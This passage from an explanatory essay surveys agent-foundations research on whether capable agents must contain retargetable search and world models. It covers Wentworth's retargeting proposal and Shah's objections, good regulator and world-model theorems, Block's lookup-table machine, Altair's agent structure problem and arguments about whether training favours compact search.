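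1. The system has an internal concept for something people would want it to aim at, such as human values or what the user intends. Wentworth bases this on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, roughly the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts.
2. Training has given the system a general-purpose, retargetable search process.

People would then find the concept and the search process, and make the concept the goal of the search. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, for example, people would set the goal to "doors" instead of hoping that training on red doors had taught the agent to seek doors rather than red objects.

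This appeals to Wentworth because it would remove the problem of *inner alignment*, which is getting a system to adopt the goal its trainers had in mind. People would still have to choose a good goal, and he would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that people would have to express the goal in the system's own concepts and probably reset it repeatedly during training. He suggests that a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous.

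If programmers built the search process themselves, they would know where it was, but they would still have to find the right concept in whatever the system had learned about the world.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed in the comments on Wentworth's essay that the proposal was a useful baseline, but he doubted that capable systems would contain such a process. He considered their containing one a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also preferred methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, one could point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can find that system's goal.

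His other objection is that most of the optimization may happen in deciding which plans to consider. A system with limited computing power can't compare 10^100 plans, but it might compare a million. Suppose that only one plan in 10^100 is good enough. Finding such a plan takes about 332 bits of optimization, and choosing the best of a million plans provides about 20. Whatever proposes those million plans has to provide the other 312. If it learned to propose plans for an old goal, choosing among them by a new goal may achieve little, because all of them may suit the new goal badly.

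Wentworth replied that a system could use problem relaxation to produce heuristics for the new goal, and that many of its old heuristics would still apply. On this view, the travel agent would work out new suggestions when a customer asked for snow.

Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that goal, as in Stockfish. In the other, the system chooses subgoals and passes them to a search procedure. Wentworth had the second design in mind. Shah pointed out that some other part of such a system decides what to search for, and asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed goal.

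Wentworth's answer was to change only the "outermost call" of the search. On the trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, that is the call with Seattle as its goal. Inner calls have places on the way, such as Sacramento, as their goals. Someone who replaces Seattle with Denver should leave the planner free to choose new places on the way. Changing the goal of every call to Denver would stop the planner from solving any smaller problem first.

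Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this design and that his point about proposing plans didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be more specialised, with search playing a minor part. The remaining disagreement is mainly empirical. Stockfish is good evidence that a searcher built for one goal can be hard to retarget, but it is weaker evidence about a system that must constantly set itself new subgoals, since such a system benefits from heuristics that work for many of them.

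Xu's worry applies even to fairly general systems. He argued that people can pursue almost any goal but are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A retargeted system might pursue human values less competently than it pursued its old goal, and lose out to systems that nobody had retargeted. Another commenter thought a retargeted system could still do well enough if people could retarget all the relevant systems.

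### Could one retarget an adult human?

Shah asked whether people could retarget an adult human if they could read and edit the person's brain, and he expected that they could not. Wentworth expected that they could, and cited the variety of Benito's jobs as evidence. He also expected the result to be very unlike a normal person, because he thinks most people spend most of their time reusing old answers, while someone whose search had a permanently fixed target would pursue that target single-mindedly.

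Benito's work is good evidence that people can search for ways to reach many different goals, but weaker evidence that a person has one outermost goal that somebody could replace. When an employer asks Benito to find housing for 13 people, he agrees for his own reasons, such as wanting to keep his job or help his guests. He might refuse a different request. The employer has given him a subgoal without changing how he chooses between goals. If that choice depends on many competing wants and habits, there might be no single outermost goal to replace.

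### An attempt on a small agent

The proposal inspired an experiment on a much simpler agent. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) examines a network with about 5 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), trained for a billion steps to play Craftax. The researcher first used *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only information from the game. The agent's next aim was often obvious from its situation, so the probes' accuracy wasn't evidence that the network stored a goal. Using the probes to alter the network's activity also didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

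The researcher then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. The original agent performed as well as a retrained copy on the new task after receiving only the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most in retraining. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, and the agent could usually pursue two goals at once if it received both sets.

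This looks a little like rewriting a goal, but each new goal required further training to find the right weights, and the researcher found no single place in the agent where an arbitrary goal could be inserted. The changes may only have strengthened reactions the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. The researcher concluded that the agent had partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-term reasoning. The researcher suggests that agents based on language models might be easier to retarget, because training on large amounts of text may already have taught them about any goal people would want to give them.

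## Whether reaching many goals requires a world model

An agent can serve many goals without searching, but it might still need to know how its world works. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without building an internal picture of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*, proving that an agent that does well on a certain class of goals must have learned how its environment behaves.

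The ring of five places shows the appeal of Brooks's view. Suppose an agent's only rule is to keep walking the way it is facing, turn round if the road ahead is closed, and stop at the goal. It has no map or table, but it can get from any place to any other, even after the road between A and B closes and agent 2's table fails. It may have to walk further, as when it sets off from E towards A to reach D and walks three roads instead of one. But it never has to remember which roads are open, because it can look at each road when it gets there.

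### The good regulator theorem

An older result, the *good regulator theorem*, seems to refute Brooks. A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that successful regulation requires making a model, and that the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

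In their proof, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It must also avoid unnecessary complexity, such as random choices that don't improve the result.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a thermostat always brings the room to 20°C in mild and hot weather. In cold weather, it heats the room to 20°C half the time, at random, and otherwise lets it fall to 12°C. The room is then at 20°C with probability 5/6 and at 12°C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always turns on the heating in cold weather, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero. In general, a regulator that randomly produces either of two outcomes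 in the same state can lower the entropy by always choosing the one that is likelier overall. The best regulator without needless randomness therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby call this fixed pairing of states and responses a model. By that standard, agent 1's card for getting to C is a model of the ring. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state can also qualify. The essay also notes that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C) would score very well on entropy, because the temperature would be so predictable.

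John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the original proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so it has nothing to reconstruct. He describes four conditions under which a regulator really would have to store a model:

1. It makes the best possible decisions.
2. Its information arrives in at least two stages, so it has to keep some of the earlier information until it decides.
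3. It stores as little as it can.
4. The later information can set it many different problems, enough for any difference in what it should believe about the system to affect the best decision in at least one of them.

For example, a traveller might study the roads on Monday and learn the destination on Tuesday. If the destination is always C, the traveller can throw away the map and keep a card listing four turns. But if the traveller could be told to do anything on Tuesday, they have to keep every fact about the roads that might matter. Wentworth shows that under his conditions the stored information is equivalent to the probabilities the regulator should assign to the possible states of the system. The regulator has to store this model because its task can vary, a case the original theorem doesn't consider. However, the result assumes that the regulator always makes the best possible decision,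 which no real agent does.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem differently. They proved that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. These beliefs may be trivial, so their theorem covers the many simulated creatures in artificial life research that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses to describe the agent this way. Their theorem therefore applies very widely, but it doesn't show whether an agent knows anything substantial about its world.

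### A theorem about goals

Richens and colleagues ask how much someone could work out about an environment from an agent's policy, given how well the agent achieves its goals. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action can have several possible results, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

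The simplest goal is to be in one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n of these subgoals, where n is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

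The agent is allowed a *failure rate*, δ, measured against the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best agent's chance. If the best agent succeeds at a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can ask such an agent what it would do for different goals can estimate every P in the environment. For n greater than 1, the error in each estimate is at most

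√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and 0.053 when n = 201. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success (δ = 0.9) would reveal P to within about 0.105 if it maintained that ratio to a depth of n = 451.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the behavior of an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51 reveals P only to within about 0.021, about twice its value. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need to learn only the more common transitions.

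### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose the ring also has a ferry from A that lands at B with probability 0.7 and otherwise drifts to E. An experimenter gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed:

- Take a first step clockwise, then make ten ferry crossings from A and land at B at most k times.
- Take a first step anticlockwise, then make ten ferry crossings from A and land at B more than k times.

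The agent can't influence where the ferry lands. Its only important decision is the first step, which commits it to one of the two bets. The experimenter repeats the question for different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k landings at B | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | anticlockwise |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | anticlockwise |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | clockwise |
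| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | clockwise |

The best possible agent switches to clockwise when k reaches 7, so the experimenter estimates P as 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to make the same choices. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could choose the worse option at k = 7, because that option's 0.38 chance of success is more than 60% of the better option's 0.62. It might then switch at 8, and the experimenter would estimate P as 0.8. More crossings make the estimate more precise. Each crossing adds two subgoals, taking the ferry and landing in the right place, so ten crossings and the first step make a goal of depth 21.

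The experimenter can repeat this for every action in every state and so reconstruct the whole environment. The proof requires the agent to do well only on these bets, not on every goal of the same depth.

### Which goals require a model

Whether an agent needs a world model depends more on the kind of goals it can reach than on how many. An agent that always walks clockwise round the intact ring can visit any list of destinations in order, so it can achieve goals of any depth as long as each subgoal is just to get somewhere eventually. But because it walks clockwise whatever the goal, nobody could work out even the order of the places from its policy. It fails when a goal specifies the next step, such as "go to D, then straight to C", because it walks on from D to E.

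An agent can also do without a model if its goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal of reaching one of some set of states with its next action, its policy puts no limit on what any P might be. For example, two levers might open a door with the same probability. An agent that always pulls the left one chooses optimally whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. It has to identify an action at least as good as the others, but it doesn't need the probability that any action will work. The ferry bets require more, because the agent has to compare the probabilities of different numbers of successes.

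This makes the conflict with Brooks smaller than it appears. A creature that can look before each step, try again after a mistake and take as long as it likes may need very little knowledge of what its actions lead to. It needs more when it has to commit before seeing the result. Brooks was also arguing against explicit representations, while the theorem allows the knowledge to be spread through the policy in any form. Richens and colleagues still conclude that developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a world model by training agents without one. If they are right, training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning how its environment works.

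### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The researchers then used the agents' choices to estimate the probability of each result.

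With questions of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 reduced these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031. Deeper questions can't extract knowledge the agent never had, so they help only up to a point.

Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error fell roughly as n^−1/2, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 4%. The theorem's formula has the same rate, so an agent's choices may reveal what it knows even if it isn't competent at everything.

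However, the agents were planners that estimated the probabilities from their random walks and used them to work out their choices. The procedure was given only the choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an imperfect agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one, so that claim depends on the proof.

### Encoding a model without using it

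Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. For example, a reader can recover the whole map from agent 2's table of 20 entries, but agent 2 only ever looks up one entry at a time.

A table can also pass the ferry test. It needs 11 entries, one for each k from 0 to 10, with "anticlockwise" for 0 to 6 and "clockwise" for the rest. An experimenter could infer from the table that P is about 0.7, but the table doesn't calculate any probabilities, because whoever wrote it did that beforehand. Since a planner and a stored list of good answers can both pass the theorem's test, passing it is not evidence of general-purpose search.

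Whether such a table has a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a model. The table has a model if that means an outsider could reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices, but not if it means the agent can consult the information when it needs to.

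An agent's world model can also be better than its choices suggest. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model might still plan badly, so their procedure could miss the model while a probe of the agent's internal activity might find it. Similarly, the network that learned Manhattan from random walks had an accurate map but lost track of where it was.

### How much competence is realistic

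In principle, the theorem lets us extract an almost perfect model from a mediocre agent if the goals are deep enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, show that this is hard to achieve. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and the agent is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal on which it does worse. Long goals can compound small weaknesses. If an agent's chance of success at one step is 90% of the best possible, and a goal requires 22 independent successes at that step, its chance of achieving the goal is less than 10% of the best possible.

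They therefore examine one transition at a time and certify those that the agent handles well. In one test, an agent had learned a partly inaccurate model of a 625-cell maze and used A* to plan its routes. It consistently found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when sent to a pen and paper placed at transitions that had failed certification.

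To certify a transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues argue that an outside check like this is necessary. They prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent could therefore infer the wrong world model.

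### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows its current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its results are weaker.

If the agent randomises, the failure rate has to be below one half for the procedure to work. Exactly one of the two alternatives in each ferry bet must happen, so an agent that chooses by tossing a coin wins half the time whatever P is. It therefore has at least half the best agent's chance of winning without knowing anything about the ferry. Below one half the procedure works, but its guarantee is looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.079 at depth 201, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for an agent that doesn't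 randomise.

The theorem also holds for agents that see only part of their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach A and take the ferry as often as it needs to. After choosing its first step, it doesn't have to know where it is or realise that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes notes that the agent only has to understand how to calculate which bet is more likely to succeed. He adds that the theorem might fail if agents were also judged on their speed.

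The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true states. If every place on the ring looks the same, nothing the agent does changes what it sees, so an agent that knows nothing about the roads does as well as any other. A goal of landing at B still requires knowledge of the ferry, even if the agent can't recognise B.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough to estimate P if the agent doesn't randomise. An experimenter could have it choose between landing at B several times in a row and missing B once. If P is 0.7, the chance of missing once is 0.3 and the chance of three landings in a row is 0.343, so the best agent bets on the landings. If the bet requires four landings, their chance is only 0.24, so it bets on the miss. These two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

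### When the world changes

In all these theorems about goals, the environment stays the same while the agent's goal changes. Agents 2 and 3 behaved differently only when a road closed, so how an agent responds to changes in its environment also matters.

Suppose a traveller going from C to A plans the route C, B, A, and the road between B and A closes during the trip. A traveller who only carries out the original plan gets stuck at B, while one who can revise the plan crosses that road off the map, searches again and goes back through C, D and E to A.

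A third traveller could carry instructions for every possible situation. Marcel Schoppers, a researcher in robotics, called this kind of policy a *universal plan* in 1987. Each of the five roads on the ring can be open or closed, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible conditions. A universal plan needs a 20-entry table for each condition, or 640 entries in total. At B, this traveller looks up the table for a ring with the A–B road closed and takes the same detour as the traveller who replans.

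Universal plans save thinking time during the trip, but they can become enormous. A ring with 1,000 roads has 2^1,000 possible conditions, a 302-digit number, while a map needs only one mark per road to show whether it is open. A universal plan also covers only the changes that its designer considered. If someone builds a bridge from B to E, an agent that can add it to its map will go from B to A in two roads. A traveller who relies on the 640 entries will still take four roads, because none of the entries includes the bridge.

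An outside observer may still find it hard to tell whether an agent is replanning. Zhu points out that a policy can take the agent's whole history as its input, and that in an unfamiliar environment that history helps to identify how things work. A fixed policy could therefore include the rule "if you have found the A–B road closed, go through E". If the policy covered every possible history, an agent following it would behave just like one that revises its map. To tell the two apart by behaviour, an experimenter needs a change that nobody has prepared the agent for.

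### Knowing what causes what

An agent that adapts to many changes in its environment needs more knowledge than one that only pursues new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which is a model of what causes what. This model becomes more accurate as the agent's performance gets closer to perfect.

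Suppose a household robot knows that using the toaster produces both smoke and an alarm 80% of the time, and otherwise neither. This is enough for it to pursue any goal involving smoke and the alarm, as long as the kitchen stays the same. The robot doesn't need to know whether the smoke sets off the alarm or the alarm releases the smoke, because the probabilities are the same either way.

Now someone takes the battery out of the alarm, and the robot's goal is to make toast without smoke. Removing the battery makes the toaster safe to use if the alarm was releasing the smoke, but makes no difference if the smoke was setting off the alarm. The robot can't tell from the 80% figure which is true. Richens and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to argue that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged one. They leave open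 how much causal knowledge new goals require, since knowing what one's own actions lead to is already a kind of causal knowledge.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that to keep getting a good result when anything might change, an agent has to know what directly affects the result. Those causes can change too, so it also has to know what affects them, and so on back through everything that contributes to the result. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the proof to cases where the agent's actions change its environment, as when a factory robot moves tools and transforms products.

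The requirement of a large set of changes is important. The agent that turns round at closed roads can handle any single closure on the ring without causal knowledge, but if someone builds a side road from C to a new place F, the agent will walk past the turning every time. As with new goals, the theorem describes what a successful agent must know but not how it decides what to do. A universal plan that covered all the changes would encode the same causal model as an agent that works out a new plan after each one.

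## Stored responses that imitate a planner

A traveller with a table of 640 stored entries takes the same detour around a closed road as one who replans. A larger table could cover new bridges, and a still larger one everything an experimenter had time to try. Ned Block imagined such a table for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and concluded that sensible behaviour is never enough to show that a machine is intelligent.

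### Block's machine

Block was arguing against the view, based on the Turing test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say.

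The machine then works as follows.

1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line.
3. The judge types another remark.
4. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line.

The machine continues like this until the hour is up. All its replies are sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may know very little about chess even though the moves are brilliant.

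Block argues that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own. This is his reply to the objection that programmers supply the intelligence of every machine. The General Problem Solver's loop could find x = 4 without anyone having found it first, while Block's machine can type only lines that somebody has already written.

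The machine would be enormous. Block estimates that there are about 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute his opponents, because they are making a claim about what intelligence is. But size matters to anyone asking whether a particular rat or network plans, because they can rule out any table that wouldn't fit inside it.

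Block also thinks that a much smaller machine might do as well as most people, who misread questions and get bored. It could combine some stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code by looking for words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. A mixture of stored answers and simple tricks is a more realistic alternative to a planner than a complete table.

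Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows it to be unintelligent, not its internal processes. That dispute depends on what "intelligent" means. General-purpose search is by definition an internal process, so however well a machine talks, it doesn't have general-purpose search if it only looks up replies.

### Where the table came from

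Dovetail traces the discussion of this problem in agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant thought the question was too vague for a definite answer, but he hoped that looking for definitions that would make the answer "yes" might clarify what an agent is.

Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a straightforward counterexample, because the only way to find a good table may be to use an agent. Agent 2's table for the ring has 20 entries with two possible turns each, so there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to fill it in. Somebody had to find the only one that gives the shortest route every time. A program could print all million tables, but a person would still have to pick out the right one. He therefore suggested that when a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like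 architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention.

The conjecture also covers the dung beetle if evolution counts as agent-like, and Garrabrant was inclined to define "agent-like" broadly enough to include evolution. But counting a system's history makes the conjecture less useful for prediction. Knowing that a planner wrote agent 2's table doesn't help us predict that agent 2 will get stuck at the closed road.

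In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth wants a theorem that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it contained them would not be enough. The search process must also be a module that takes in a goal, produces a plan, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system.

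In a comment on the essay, Alex Flint described an agent that would plan well without being divided into such modules. Suppose an agent has to decide how many minutes to allow for a drive. The drive takes 30 minutes on a clear road and 50 in a traffic jam, and the agent's evidence makes a clear road three times as likely as a jam. The penalty is the square of the difference between the allowance and the actual time. A modular agent would store the probabilities, 75% and 25%, and then calculate the best allowance, 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35 minutes.

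Flint's agent starts with any allowance, say 60 minutes. It repeatedly considers one possible state of the road, checks how well that state fits the evidence, and moves the allowance slightly towards the time the drive would then take, with a larger move when the fit is better. The allowance settles near 35 minutes, but the agent never stores an overall estimate of the traffic, so an investigator would not find a separate world model. Flint accepts that his agent generally needs more computation and says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version keeps modelling and planning apart. Without such a proof, we can't assume that an agent that performs well has the modules Wentworth wants.

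### Altair's formalisation

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair proposes a way to state the problem mathematically. It amounts to filtering a large collection of policies and asking what the ones that remain have in common.

1. Choose a class of environments, such as all mazes of a certain kind.
2. Choose a class of policies, describing each in a way that shows its internal structure as well as its behaviour.
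3. Run every policy in every environment for T steps and score its overall performance.
4. Discard every policy whose score falls short of the ideal by more than ε.
5. Discard every policy whose description is longer than L.
6. Work out how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

Let S be a policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for result is a lower bound for every policy π that survives:

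S(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

Someone could then enter a trained network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done, and get a lower bound on its agent structure. The bound is trivially true if f is always 0. Altair hopes that f rises towards 1 as policies run for longer, come closer to ideal performance and face a tighter limit on description length. He keeps that limit, L, at least as long as the description of a real agent, because no ten-line program can do much.

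This is still a research programme. Altair says it isn't even a conjecture, because most of the objects in it, including S, are undefined. He thinks some version is probably true, but he would be equally excited by a proof that a policy can perform robustly without any agent structure.

### How a table grows

Altair's length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table that assigns an action to everything an agent has observed so far needs a row for each possible history. If the agent makes one of two observations at each step, there are 2^20, or about a million, histories of 20 steps and 2^40, or about a trillion, histories of 40 steps. At 300 steps there are more histories than atoms in the observable universe. A rule such as "turn left if most of your observations so far were red" stays the same length regardless of the number of steps.

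Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) turns this into a test. Suppose a closed box contains a program of known length that has given the right output for N different inputs. If the program is a lookup table, it must contain all N inputs and all N outputs. It can save space by giving each entry a code, with shorter codes for entries that occur more often, but there is a limit to how much this helps. If nᵢ is the number of times that entry i appears among the 2N entries, the table takes up at least

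Σ nᵢ log₂(2N / nᵢ) bits

A table for N tests needs 2N log₂(2N) bits if no entry appears twice. It first outgrows a 10,000-bit program at 502 tests, where it needs about 10,011 bits, so a box with a program of that size that passes all 502 must contain something other than a table. If the right output were the same every time, a table for 502 inputs would need only about 5,500 bits, so Harwood recommends inputs that should produce many different outputs.

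The test shows only that the program isn't a pure table. It may calculate a different function that agrees on every input tested, or it may combine calculation with lookup. For example, a program could square a number's last digit by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a list of ten. One commenter argued that nearly all real programs mix the two, and that knowing which algorithm a program uses is usually more important than knowing whether it is a table. Harwood agreed that programs differ in many such ways but maintained that knowing whether a program is a table helps predict what it will do with new inputs.

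*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly predicts that a system with a lookup table can respond to unfamiliar inputs or goals only by some naive kind of interpolation. For example, a system that looks up directions in a table might handle an unlisted town by using the entry for the nearest listed one, which could be on the wrong side of a river.

### A short rule that isn't a planner

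Excluding tables still leaves short policies that don't plan, such as Altair's left-wall rule for mazes without loops. A five-by-five grid has 557,568,000 such mazes in which every cell is reachable. A table would need a route for each, but the rule solves them all and fits in a sentence. The rule is also shorter than a program that draws a map and searches it, so a stricter length limit would exclude the planner before the wall follower.

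The wall-following rule does well because the test is easy. If the score counts moves, the rule can do very badly. When the end of a five-by-five maze is one cell away on the right, a wall follower may go through all the other passages first and take 47 moves instead of one. In a maze with loops, it can circle forever without reaching a goal beside a block of wall that doesn't connect to the outer wall.

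Changing the environments or the scoring removes this rule, but it doesn't show that only planners remain. Someone could add "if you return to your starting point, cross over and follow another wall", which would help in some mazes and fail in others. A theorem would have to show that any collection of such rules that does well in every environment of the class is either too long or a planner. Nobody has proved this for a realistic class of environments.

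### What the proofs have reached

The results so far are about what information a successful agent must have. They don't show that the agent searches, and neither does the theorem that capable goal-seekers encode a world model.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much information the best policy for an unknown environment gives about that environment. If the environment has n states and m actions, and every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, which is exactly the space needed to list one action for each state. A plain table of actions therefore contains all the information. Harwood and colleagues say that their result does not show what form a world model must take.

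*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents that do well on average at certain bets must remember whatever the bets depend on. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a bridge is open. Half the time it has heard a flood warning. The bridge is closed in 80% of cases after a warning and in 20% without one. An agent that remembers the warning can win 80% of its bets, while one that forgets it wins 50% however it bets, a shortfall of 37.5% relative to the best possible rate. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must therefore have kept some trace of the warning.

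A fixed rule such as "after a warning, bet on closed" would be enough. Nayebi also shows that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks in the test, since no theorem can prove that an agent must keep a distinction that never affects its success. These results make progress on Altair's problem, but they show that an agent has memory and knowledge of the world, which a stored policy can have too.

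### The argument from compactness

Even if success doesn't require search, training or evolution might still tend to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues argued that this is likely because a search procedure can replace a very long list of good responses. Wentworth extended their argument to general-purpose search. It depends on five premises:

- The agent faces many different tasks.
- Training or evolution favours compact policies.
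- A search procedure is more compact than the stored answers it replaces.
- The agent can afford to search when it has to act.
- Searching on subproblems favours a procedure that accepts many different goals.

Ivan Vendrov disputed much of this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors.

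### Varied tasks and new ones

An agent with only one task can store the answer, so the argument needs tasks to vary. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, thought it understated the importance of this variation. Agents in the real world often meet new situations, for which they can't have memorised a response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to be general, whether or not selection favours compact policies. Ruthenis expected the pressure to be even stronger when agents have to survive in entirely new environments, and suspected that this is how human intelligence evolved. Wentworth agreed that the point was important and missing from his essay.

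An agent that had memorised a million different five-by-five mazes would recognise only about one in 560 random mazes of that size. But the wall follower would get through unfamiliar mazes as easily as familiar ones, so novelty rules out pure memory without necessarily favouring search. To favour search, the tasks must also lack shortcuts that work on all of them. Vendrov accepts that training might produce search in such cases, and gives agents in randomised mazes as an example. For that example to hold, the mazes would presumably need loops or a limit on the number of moves.

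### Does training favour compact policies?

Wentworth thinks so because a policy that uses fewer of a network's weights leaves more of them free to take any value. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1. A policy that fixes 20 of them can occur in 2^80 ways, while one that fixes 50 can occur in 2^50 ways. If both perform equally well and training is equally likely to stop at any setting that works, training will produce the compact policy about a billion times as often as the other.

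The example assumes that many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Vladimir Nesov defended the idea that simple behaviours fill more of the space of possible weights, but Vendrov pointed out to him that this isn't always true. If the whole model is a single square grid of numbers, every change to the numbers changes what it does, and hardly any random grid produces one of the simpler behaviours. The argument therefore applies only to networks with redundant weights. Large networks generally have some, but Vendrov doubted that they have nearly enough. If most of their weights were redundant, he argued, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about a factor of two before performance fell dramatically.

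Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free would already be a lot. He also doubted that one can always remove a weight for each free direction. For example, if a network works whenever the product of two weights is 10, raising one and lowering the other to compensate has no effect, but setting either to zero would break the network.

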